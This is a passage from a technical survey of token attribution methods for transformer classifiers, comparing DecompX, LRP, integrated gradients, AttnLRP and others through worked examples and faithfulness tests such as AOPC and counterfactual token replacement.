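LRP starts from the logit and works backwards. Suppose unit j receives zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and the method has already assigned it a score Rⱼ. The basic rule gives each input i a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The score passes back through an activation function unchanged. Transformers need further rules, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed treating the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants. As a result, when the network multiplies a value by an attention weight, the value gets the whole score.

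Arras and colleagues prove that all these rules amount to Gradient×Input on a partly frozen network. For the basic rule, let dⱼ be the gradient of the logit with respect to zⱼ, and suppose Rⱼ = zⱼdⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to zᵢ is Σⱼ wᵢⱼdⱼ, so the Gradient×Input score of input i is zᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼdⱼ. Replacing dⱼ with Rⱼ/zⱼ gives the LRP rule. Passing the score back unchanged through an activation function is the same as holding the ratio of its output to its input fixed, as DecompX does.

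Arras and colleagues prove this for LRP and do not extend it to DecompX. However, their proofs and the derivation above together imply that LRP with these rules and DecompX without biases give every token the same score, so test results for one are also evidence about the other. Both leave out the biases' part, so the scores add up to the logit minus c. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to test the code, since the total should then equal the logit. LRP also scores every unit in the network, but for one label at a time, while DecompX splits every internal vector by token and covers all labels in a single run.

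Freezing the standard deviation also fixes a defect of ordinary Gradient×Input. Ali and colleagues show that when Gradient×Input passes through a layer normalisation, the total score is multiplied by ε/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about 1/100,000 of the score remains.

Normalisation turns the vector (4, 0) into (1, −1), as it does any two-entry vector whose first entry is larger, if we ignore ε. Small changes to the input therefore don't change the output, so the Gradient×Input scores are zero. But if we fix the standard deviation at 2, the first output becomes (x₁ − x₂)/4. Its slopes are 1/4 and −1/4, and the scores are 1 and 0, which add up to the correct output of 1.

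The Gradient×Input form is also easier to program. Software that applies the LRP rules explicitly has to add a small stabilising term to zⱼ in case it is close to zero, and this term can distort the scores. Arras and colleagues instead mark certain numbers as constants in PyTorch and let it compute the gradients, which avoids dividing by zⱼ. In their tests, their version of AttnLRP, a variant of LRP, ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the software released by AttnLRP's developers on BERT-base, and about 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

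### How "not" can score zero

In a hypothetical classifier with a single attention head, the logit is the head's output at [CLS]. For the text "not good", "good" has a value of 4, while "not" and [CLS] have values of 0.

The head computes its weights by exponentiating each token's raw score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the exponentials are 9 for "good", 35 for "not" and 1 for [CLS]. The weight on "good" is 9/45 = 0.2, and the logit is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Without "not", the weight on "good" would be 9/10 = 0.9 and the logit would be 3.6. So "not" lowers the logit by 2.8, entirely by reducing the weight on "good".

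DecompX multiplies each token's value by its weight, which gives +0.8 to "good" and 0 to "not". The shares add up to the logit, but the heat map shows "good" as mildly positive, while "not" seems to have no influence. This is correct for the frozen network, because its weight on "good" stays at 0.2 even if "not" is removed.

A share can have the wrong sign. If "not" had a value of 0.5, its share would be about +0.39 and the logit about 1.19. DecompX would then show "not" as evidence for the label, even though removing it would still raise the logit to 3.6.

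In a real BERT classifier, "not" would rarely get exactly zero, because an earlier layer can mix part of the vector for "not" into the vector for "good", and DecompX tracks that part. But DecompX leaves out any effect that works through the attention weights, and the total doesn't show how large that effect is.

Holding the standard deviation fixed can hide a token's influence in the same way. Suppose one token contributes (2, −2, 0, 0) to a vector, another contributes (0, 0, 4, −4), and the logit is the first entry after normalisation. The standard deviation is about 3.16, so the logit is about 0.63, and DecompX assigns all of it to the first token. Without the second token, the standard deviation and the logit would both be about 1.41, so the second token more than halves the logit but receives no share of it.

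Integrated gradients does give "not" a nonzero score in the attention example, because the attention weights change along its path. If the two words start from zero vectors while [CLS] stays fixed, and the raw attention scores and the values grow in proportion to the word vectors, "good" gets about +2.01 and "not" about −1.21, which add up to 0.8.

It is debatable whether DecompX's zero for "not" is an error, because DecompX divides up the logit of 0.8, and none of that came from the vector for "not". Removing a token is an imperfect test too. Cui and Fan give the example of a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so a removal test gives him all the credit. In the attention example, the removal effects are 0.8 for "good" and −2.8 for "not", which add up to −2 instead of 0.8, so there is no reason to require a score of exactly −2.8 for "not". But someone who asks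 why the classifier didn't rate the text more highly needs to see a negative score for "not", and with fixed weights DecompX can't give one here.

A user can look for this problem by removing a token, rerunning the classifier, and comparing the change in the logit with the token's share. The two would match exactly in the frozen network without biases. A large mismatch means the token affects the logit partly through numbers that DecompX holds fixed, or that removing the token disturbed the classifier, for example by shifting the positions of later words.

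### Evidence that cancels inside a unit

Suppose two tokens contribute +3 and −4 to a ReLU unit. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0, and DecompX sets both tokens' shares at that unit to 0. But the unit would have output 3 without the second token, so DecompX does not record that the second token suppressed the first token's contribution.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same problem. At stage t of its path the unit receives 3t − 4t = −t, which is never positive, so the slope is zero along the whole path and both scores are zero. The two methods agree because, if f(0) = 0, the average slope of f between 0 and h is f(h)/h, which is the ratio DecompX uses. At a single unit, DecompX therefore applies integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so the two methods can differ only when a network has several steps.

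BERT's GELU function reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At an input of −1 the ratio is about 0.16, so the shares are about +0.48 and −0.63. Without the second token the output would be almost 3, so most of that token's suppressing effect is still missing from its share. GELU also has a slope of about −0.08 at −1, so a small increase in the first token's contribution would lower the output even though its share is positive.

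Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that a different ratio for each token's part might capture the activation function more accurately. They chose a single ratio because it is efficient and keeps the total exact.

However, the scores can add up to the exact total without both being zero. The Shapley value with a zero baseline averages each token's effect over both orders of adding them. If the +3 comes first, the output rises to 3 and then falls back to 0. If the −4 comes first, the output stays at 0. The resulting scores, +1.5 and −1.5, add up to the correct total and show the conflict. Integrated gradients can also show it if the baseline already includes the first token's contribution, which gives the second token a score of −3. Both results depend on considering a state in which only the first token is present. DecompX never does this, and neither does integrated gradients with a zero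 baseline, because it brings in both tokens together.

### Two networks with the same function

The two networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT and LRP always give the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

We can apply the DecompX rules to them by hand, again at the input (3, 1), where both output 1. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ in that order.

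| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DecompX without biases | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| DecompX with AbsDot | 2.25, −1.25 | 2, −1 |

Every ReLU in the two networks has a positive input here, so all the ratios are 1 and both frozen networks compute x₁ − 1 − x₂. The difference in the last row comes from the bias of −1. f adds the bias after combining the two inputs, and AbsDot splits it three to one between their contributions of 3 and −1. g subtracts the 1 from x₁ before combining it with x₂, so x₁ receives all of the bias.

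Without biases, DecompX gives the two networks the same scores because they use only ReLU. A ReLU unit's ratio of output to input equals its slope, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. Freezing the ratio therefore doesn't change the gradient, which depends only on the function the network computes. *Dual Decomposition of Convex Optimization Layers for Consistent Attention in Medical Images* (2022) cites a more general result from 2017, that in ReLU networks without biases, LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline are both equivalent to Gradient×Input.

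BERT has biases, smooth activation functions, normalisation and attention, and any of these can make the scores depend on how a network computes its function. Attention is the clearest case. Suppose that one network computes x₁·x₂ by using x₁ as a weight on the value x₂, and another uses x₂ as a weight on x₁. At (2, 1) both output 2. With the weights frozen, the first network gives the whole 2 to x₂ and the second gives it to x₁. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 1 in both networks. (Real attention weights come from a softmax, so this is a simplification.)

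In BERT, each attention head adds a bias to the values, and the layer adds another bias after combining the heads. Because the attention weights add up to 1, a constant can be moved from the first bias to the second without changing any prediction. GlobEnc includes the first bias but drops the second, so the move could change its scores. DecompX avoids this particular problem by merging the two biases before dividing them.

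Sundararajan and colleagues object to such differences because a network often has more parameters than its function needs. The random starting point may then determine which of two equivalent sets of parameters training reaches, and the scores would vary with it.

A user may still want to explain this particular network's computation. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their work does not address the logic a network employs. Arras and colleagues mention pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network, as one use for relevance scores inside a model, and for that purpose the difference between f and g matters.

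This reply justifies scores that depend on the implementation, but it doesn't justify ignoring how the network computed its attention weights. In the "not good" example, the network used "not" to calculate the weight of 0.2, so an account of that computation should include "not". The reply also doesn't fully support AbsDot. In g, the network does subtract the bias from x₁, but in f, no part of the network corresponds to a three-to-one split.

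### Variants that freeze other parts

ALTI-Logit, from 2023, is an extension of ALTI to language models. In the models it was built for, residual connections carry the output of every attention and feed-forward block to the last layer, where their sum determines the logit. The method first calculates how much each block added. It then divides the attention blocks' contributions among the input tokens, using ALTI's contribution matrices for the earlier layers. It holds the attention weights and standard deviations constant, but it doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back to any token. Arras and colleagues write the result as

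Σₜ Rₜ + Σₗ R̃ₗ = logit

where Rₜ is the score of token t and R̃ₗ is the contribution of the feed-forward block in layer l. If the logit is 2 and the feed-forward blocks contribute 1.2, the token scores explain only 0.8.

ALTI-Logit is not available for an ordinary BERT classifier. Arras and colleagues adapted it to Llama models but not to BERT. Adapting it to BERT would have required a substantial redesign, because BERT normalises the vector after each residual connection, and its final vector is therefore not a plain sum of what the blocks added.

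AttnLRP, from 2024, is meant to account for the attention weights, which DecompX holds fixed. Where the network multiplies a weight by a value, the method gives half of the score to each. It uses ordinary Gradient×Input to pass the weight's half back through the softmax to the raw attention scores, and then passes it on to the vectors that produced them. For "not good", the value and the weight of "good" each get 0.4 of the logit. With the same assumptions as before and no biases, the final scores are as follows.

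| Method | "good" | "not" | [CLS] | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX or LRP | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 | about 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, [CLS] fixed | 2.01 | −1.21 | 0 | 0.80 |

AttnLRP gives "not" a negative score, as it should. [CLS] also gets a score, because its vector helped determine how strongly the head attended to each word. But the scores no longer add up to the logit because, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, the softmax rule does not preserve the total. They justify this by noting that a softmax, like a layer with a bias, gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. In this small example, the missing amount happens to equal the whole logit. It may be smaller in a real model, but a user can't rely on the total as a check. In tests on subject-verb agreement, AttnLRP did better than LRP on BERT and Llama models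 and worse on GPT-2.

Like DecompX, DePass works forwards and holds the attention weights and normalisation scales constant. Hong and colleagues see an advantage in this, because fixed weights and activations remove "second-order effects". But one such effect is that of "not" on the weight of "good", so DePass would also give "not" a zero in the example. DePass can also divide a vector by attention head or by unit instead of by token.

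DePass uses a softmax rule in feed-forward networks, so it doesn't correspond to Gradient×Input on a frozen network there. The rule assigns some of the output even to tokens that contribute 0, because the exponential of 0 is 1. In long texts, these shares add up. If one token contributes 3 and 499 others contribute 0, the first gets e³/(e³ + 499), or about 4% of the output, and the others get the rest. DecompX would assign all of it to the first token. Contributions of exactly zero are rare in practice, but many very small ones would have nearly the same effect. Hong and colleagues compare the softmax with other ways of dividing the output.

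The table compares the methods for a text of N tokens, where integrated gradients uses m steps. Of the methods whose scores sum to an exact total, only integrated gradients lets the attention weights, normalisation scales and activations all vary, but it needs many more passes through the model and requires choosing a baseline.

| Method | What it holds constant | What the scores add up to | Cost |
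|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX with AbsDot | Attention weights, normalisation scales, activation ratios | The logit | One forward run with N² decomposed vectors, for all labels |
| DecompX without biases | The same | The logit minus the effect of the biases | The same, or one forward and one backward pass per label |
| LRP with the rules above | The same | The logit minus the effect of the biases | One forward and one backward pass per label |
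| AttnLRP | Normalisation scales, activation ratios | No exact total, because of the softmax rule | One forward and one backward pass per label |
| ALTI-Logit | Attention weights, normalisation scales | The logit minus the effects of the biases and feed-forward blocks | Two forward passes, the second one specially designed |
| DePass | Attention weights, normalisation scales, unit outputs | The logit | One forward run with N² decomposed vectors |
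| Gradient×Input | Nothing | No fixed total | One forward and one backward pass per label |
| Integrated gradients | Nothing | The output minus the output at the baseline | m forward and m backward passes per label, with m often 20 to 300 |

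## Tests that mask tokens and watch the prediction

DecompX leaves out a token's effect on the attention weights, and integrated gradients depends on a baseline that nobody can prove correct. To find out how much such weaknesses matter, researchers usually take the tokens a method ranks highest, replace them with [MASK], rerun the classifier, and record how far the probability of the predicted label falls. A large fall suggests that the classifier relied on those tokens.

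### Scoring a ranking

In the made-up DecompX scores for "Slow but deeply moving.", the "positive" logit exceeded the "negative" one by 3.0, which gives "positive" a probability of 95%. "Moving" contributed 2.7 to this difference, "deeply" 1.1, "but" 0.7, the full stop −0.2 and "slow" −1.7. The special tokens, which stay in place during the test, contributed the other 0.4. If masking a token removed exactly its contribution, which is simpler than what a real classifier does, masking the tokens from the highest score to the lowest would give these results.

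| Masked so far | Logit difference | Probability of "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0.95 | |
| moving | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| moving, deeply | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| moving, deeply, but | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| All except "slow" | −1.3 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| All five | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The average fall is 0.58. This is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(x) − p(xᵢ)]

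Here p is the probability of the predicted label, N is the number of tokens that can be masked, and xᵢ is the text with the first i tokens of the ranking masked. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when masking starts with the highest-scoring token, so a larger value is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when masking starts with the lowest-scoring token, so a smaller value is better. In the example, sufficiency is 0.05 because masking "slow" first makes the review look more positive. Masking the lowest-scoring 80% of tokens is the same as keeping only the top 20%, which is how other papers describe sufficiency.

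Papers differ in how many tokens they mask and how they average the results. Edin and colleagues mask one more token at each step until none is left, then average over the steps. The last step gives the same fall for every ranking, so it adds the same amount to every method's score. Modarressi and colleagues mask K% of the tokens, average the fall over all test texts, and then average over several values of K. Sanyal and Ren mask only the top 20%. Partly because of these differences, integrated gradients has a comprehensiveness of 0.237 for BERT on SST-2 in Sanyal and Ren's paper and 0.340 in the DecompX paper. Readers can compare such scores only within a paper.

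Masking tokens together also catches some effects that masking them one at a time would miss. In Modarressi and colleagues' example, "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may leave the prediction unchanged because the other is enough, so each would look unimportant.

### DecompX's results in 2023

Modarressi and colleagues compared DecompX with earlier methods on SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), MNLI (entailment), QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and HateXplain (hate speech). The table gives the AOPC for BERT-base when masking starts with the most important tokens. The last three rows show results for versions of DecompX with parts removed.

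| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
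| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX did best on all four datasets, by a wide margin on SST-2 and a much smaller margin on QNLI. It also did best when masking started with the least important tokens, where the average fall on SST-2 was −0.001, compared with 0.040 for ALTI and 0.062 for integrated gradients. When only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest were kept, accuracy fell by 2.64% from 92.89%. It fell by 7.34% with the best of the other vector-based methods and by 15.6% with the best gradient method.

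The biases hardly affect the ranking, and leaving them out improved the AOPC slightly on three datasets. The feed-forward networks matter a lot on SST-2 but not at all on QNLI. Adding them to GlobEnc raised its AOPC on every dataset, though on SST-2 only from 0.307 to 0.326. Modarressi and colleagues found that a version of DecompX without the head, the feed-forward networks or the biases beat GlobEnc, even when GlobEnc included the feed-forward networks. This supports their claim that reducing vectors to single numbers between layers loses information.

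They also trained a new BERT model on only the top-ranked tokens of each text (20% for single sentences and 40% for pairs). On SST-2, the new model reached 92.20% with DecompX's tokens, 88.30% with ALTI's and 64.56% with those from integrated gradients. Shortened texts are familiar to the new model because it trains on them. But the selection itself can reveal the label, because DecompX picks the tokens that support the label the original classifier predicted. If the classifier predicts that a mixed review is positive, DecompX keeps mainly the praise. The new model can then recover the label easily, whether or not the original classifier relied on those words.

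### Signed and unsigned scores

The comparison put integrated gradients at a disadvantage to DecompX. Modarressi and colleagues ran integrated gradients with ten steps (a step size of 0.1) and scored each token by an L2 norm, which discards the sign. They do not state the baseline. GlobEnc and ALTI produce unsigned scores by design, so DecompX was the only method in the table whose scores distinguished evidence for the label from evidence against it.

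The sign of the scores makes a large difference to AOPC. If DecompX reported only the sizes of its scores for "Slow but deeply moving.", "slow", at 1.7, would rank second after "moving". Masking "slow" next would raise the probability of "positive" from 0.57 back to 0.88. Over all five steps, the AOPC would drop from 0.58 to 0.29.

The paper's results suggest that something similar happened on SST-2. Averaged over the masking levels, the classifier's accuracy was 40.80% after masking DecompX's top tokens and 64.48% after masking those from integrated gradients. SST-2 has two labels in nearly equal numbers, so a classifier with no evidence left should still be right about half the time. For accuracy to fall well below that, masking has to remove the evidence for the predicted label and leave the evidence against it, which an unsigned ranking can do only by chance.

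The ablation of the classification head gives similar evidence. Without the head, DecompX produces one vector for each token, and Modarressi and colleagues had to use the vector's norm as the score, so this version has no sign and no link to a label. Its AOPC is lower than that of integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain, about equal on QNLI and slightly higher on MNLI. DecompX therefore has no consistent lead when both methods are unsigned. Modarressi and colleagues interpret the drop as showing the importance of the head, which is fair because DecompX needs the head to produce signed scores, but integrated gradients with summed scores is also signed.

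Modarressi and colleagues cite *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, which found that no way of reducing a token's numbers to one score is consistently better than the others. That would justify using the norm in general, but it is a weaker defence in a test that rewards a method for ranking evidence against the label last. Using ten steps probably did less harm, since Tuck and Verma found that the ranking of swapped words hardly improved between 10 and 100 steps. The 2023 results are good evidence that DecompX ranks tokens better than GlobEnc and ALTI, which cannot produce signed scores, but they don't establish that it ranks them better than integrated gradients with summed scores and a well-chosen baseline.

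### Comparing classifiers

AOPC has a further problem when researchers use it to decide which of two classifiers is easier to explain. Edin and colleagues demonstrate it with two linear models of four inputs, each of which is 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The linear models f₁ and f₂ both output 1, and their correct attributions are their weights. Removing the inputs of f₁ in order of weight lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0. The average of these falls, 0.75, is the comprehensiveness score. For f₂ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Perfect attributions therefore score better on f₂ only because f₂ concentrates its weight on one input. Their sufficiency scores differ too, at 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. The best possible score also depends on how a model combines its inputs, for example whether it needs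 both of two words or just one of them.

To see how much this matters for real classifiers, Edin and colleagues took 339 Yelp reviews of at most about 12 words and searched every masking order for the highest and lowest AOPC. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be nearly the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC across models, often to show that some kind of training makes a model more interpretable.

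Their remedy rescales each score between the limits for that model and text:

Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

(The paper's equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. The paper's algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as here.) The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both score 1.

A text of 12 tokens has 479 million masking orders, so trying them all is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the masking order one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B·N² runs of the classifier for a text of N tokens. With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. B = 5 was enough for most datasets, but the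 limits for AG News settled only at B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that several tokens in those texts have to be masked together before the prediction changes.

Normalisation mainly changed the ranking of models. Edin and colleagues ranked models by comprehensiveness before and after normalising and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation ranged from 0.25 on AG News to 0.93 on IMDB. For attribution methods ranked on the same model, it was between 0.81 and 0.99. The methods mostly keep their order because they all share the same two limits for a given model and text, so rescaling cannot reorder them on that text. Their order can change in the averages across texts, but only because texts with a narrow gap between the limits now count for more. The criticism therefore leaves the ranking of methods within the DecompX paper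 largely intact.

### A second comparison of DecompX and integrated gradients

Edin and colleagues also compared the two methods in a later test of eight: DecompX, integrated gradients, Gradient×Input, DeepLIFT, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, and the attention weights of the last layer. They used twelve models, which were versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each trained on one of five datasets. Integrated gradients started from a baseline of [MASK] tokens, the same kind of text that the test creates, and if anything this should have helped it.

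DecompX was the best method in Edin and colleagues' main example, 1,000 Yelp reviews with a median length of 52 words. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. All the other methods did much worse on the RoBERTa model too. Edin and colleagues suspect that this model combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, such as that features act independently, but they haven't tested this.

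The comparison resolves only some of the doubts about the 2023 results. Edin and colleagues plot the integrated gradients scores on Yelp without printing the values, and they don't state whether they summed each token's numbers or took the norm. On SNLI, another entailment dataset, they report that integrated gradients and LIME appear to do better than DecompX. DecompX's lead therefore depends on the task, and how the sign affects that lead is still unclear.

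### Masked texts and familiar texts

Heavily masked reviews are unfamiliar to a fine-tuned classifier, just as an all-[MASK] baseline is. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) ask, following Hooker and colleagues (2019), whether the prediction changes because the masked words carried information or because the text is now unlike anything in the training data. In the second case, the test measures how robust the classifier is to unfamiliar input. They also cite Hase and colleagues (2021), who argued that scores obtained from such inputs partly reflect the model's prior tendencies instead of what it learned from the data.

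Suppose masking a full stop changes a classifier's prediction because every training text ended with a full stop. A method that ranks the full stop first would do well in the test, although no reader would call it a reason for the prediction.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on partly erased texts, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it during the test. Retraining takes extra compute and produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words from the classifier the user wanted to explain. Masking random tokens during the original fine-tuning, as for a [MASK] baseline, would avoid the need for a second classifier.

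Modarressi and colleagues reply that BERT's pretraining included masked words, so replacing tokens with [MASK] should disturb it less than deleting them. That seems right for a few masks but less convincing for a text that is mostly masks. If masks alone disrupted the classifier, masking unimportant tokens should also lower the probability. On SST-2, masking DecompX's lowest-ranked tokens left the average probability almost unchanged, while masking its highest-ranked ones lowered it by 0.627. Some of those lowest-ranked tokens counted against the label, and losing them could have offset a disturbance from the masks. But with ALTI's unsigned scores, which don't separate tokens that support the label from tokens that count against it, masking the lowest-ranked tokens lowered the probability by only 0.040. On MNLI, masking DecompX's lowest-ranked tokens lowered it by 0.104, so the masks may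 do more damage there, or some of those tokens may have mattered.

GPT-2 fails this check. It has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were then similar, meaning that removing unimportant words changed the output about as much as removing important ones. Edin and colleagues suspect that a few end-of-text tokens in mid-sentence are enough to make the input unrecognisable to the model.

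Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tried to measure the problem directly in two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One was fine-tuned on each dataset, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions. They called a masked text off-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. On SST-2, at most 0.5% of the texts with mask tokens were off-distribution for the fine-tuned version, compared with 93% to 99% for the instruction-following version, depending on the attribution method that chose the tokens.

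This looks reassuring for fine-tuned classifiers, but the fine-tuned Gemma may have become worse at detecting the masks rather than being unaffected by them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to recognise unusual text. Another of their results supports the view that the masks left the model unaffected. With the fine-tuned version, the ranking of attribution methods stayed much the same whether they masked the tokens, deleted them, hid them from the attention mechanism or had another model rewrite them. With the instruction-following version, those replacements gave inconsistent rankings, except for the rewrites. BERT classifiers are fine-tuned too, so masking is probably a less serious problem for them than for a general language model, although nobody in these studies measured it for BERT.

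### Tests that resemble the method

Occlusion and AOPC both replace tokens and measure how far the classifier's output falls. We expect occlusion to do well on tests like AOPC even if the masks distort the classifier's behaviour, because they distort the scores and the test in the same way. Edin and colleagues list this among the existing objections to perturbation tests, which may measure how similar two methods are rather than how faithful either one is.

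In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) argue that Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures the effect, should in theory be the upper bound in tests that delete tokens and record the change in probability. This goes slightly too far, since the effects of removing single tokens don't determine the effect of removing several. But Value Zeroing did come close to the top when they deleted tokens from the inputs of two large language models and counted how often the prediction flipped. Averaged over the deletion steps and three datasets, its flip rate was 0.286 for Llama, the highest of all the methods, and 0.283 for Mistral, second to raw attention. Integrated gradients reached 0.245 and 0.252, and random attribution scores reached 0.231 and 0.238.

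*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to produce token scores that agree with the effects of removing groups of tokens. Because the correct scores are unknown, it uses the scores that would do best on ten such tests as a substitute. The network came first or joint first on all four text tasks, which used LSTM (an older recurrent design) and transformer classifiers on IMDB and AG News. This is unsurprising, because it was trained on the quantities that the tests measure. Occlusion had a better average rank than integrated gradients on three of the four tasks, including AG News with a transformer, where the average ranks were 2.7 and 5.9. The comparison did not include DecompX.

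A method's success on these tests is a problem only if the user wants to know something other than how removing words changes the prediction. Occlusion measures that effect by definition. DecompX never masks tokens, so similarity to the test can't explain its high AOPC. That similarity could have helped integrated gradients in the comparison by Edin and colleagues, where the baseline and the test both used [MASK].

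### Replacing words with other words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replace the important tokens with other words instead of masks, so that the text stays natural. A second language model, the editor, writes the replacements. They train the editor by hiding between 5% and 50% of the tokens in each labelled example and having it restore the text, given the label. It learns to fill gaps with words that suit a particular label.

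An attribution method first ranks the tokens of a text. The editor receives the text with the top 10% removed and fills the gaps, given the label that the classifier considered second most likely. If the classifier's prediction doesn't flip, the editor tries again with 20%, and so on up to 50%. A method is better if fewer tokens have to change. The table shows the average percentage over 200 texts for each dataset, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor. Texts whose prediction never flipped count as 50%.

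| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, general | IMDB, general | AG News, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient×Input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
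| SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The replacements were more natural. Even for the general version of Gemma, only 1% to 11% of the rewritten SST-2 sentences counted as off-distribution. Rankings based on the three editors agreed well with each other.

Integrated gradients did no better than a random order on the fine-tuned model. However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with five steps and a baseline of zero vectors on a model with 18 layers and two billion parameters, so the result reflects that setting more than the method. SHAP also did no better than the random order, perhaps because it too needs many samples to produce stable scores.

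The gradient norm probably succeeded for the same reason as in Tuck and Verma's detector of altered texts. The editor, like an attacker, needs the words where a change will flip the prediction. The editing test therefore favours methods that measure sensitivity, just as masking favours methods that measure the effect of removing tokens. A method that divides the logit perfectly among the tokens might do poorly on the editing test.

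The percentages also depend on the editor's skill and on the classifier. Edin and colleagues warn that tests that count changes until the prediction flips give better scores for models that rely on few words. So the higher percentages for the general version of Gemma don't by themselves prove Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's conclusion that attribution works less well there. Stronger evidence is that no method consistently beat a random order for that version on AG News. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that an editor might flip a label by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier, and that the procedure takes a lot of computation for long texts.

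### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan repair a different test, which other researchers designed in 2024 to avoid all-or-nothing masking. The test requires scores between 0 and 1 and treats each score as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps the embedding of a token with a score of 0.9 in 90% of the trials and replaces it with zeros in the rest. To measure comprehensiveness, it keeps the same embedding in only 10% of the trials. In each case, the test measures how much the model's output distribution changes and divides that change by a scale based on an all-zero input.

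A method can improve its sufficiency in this test just by giving every token a high score, because the test then keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama, the test kept 80 words on average with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. As a result, random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089, although random scores contain no information about the model.

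To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each score in a text to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average a fixed target π. For example, token scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average about 0.37. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average about 0.53, and their order stays the same. Every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. The table gives the averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention.

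| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |

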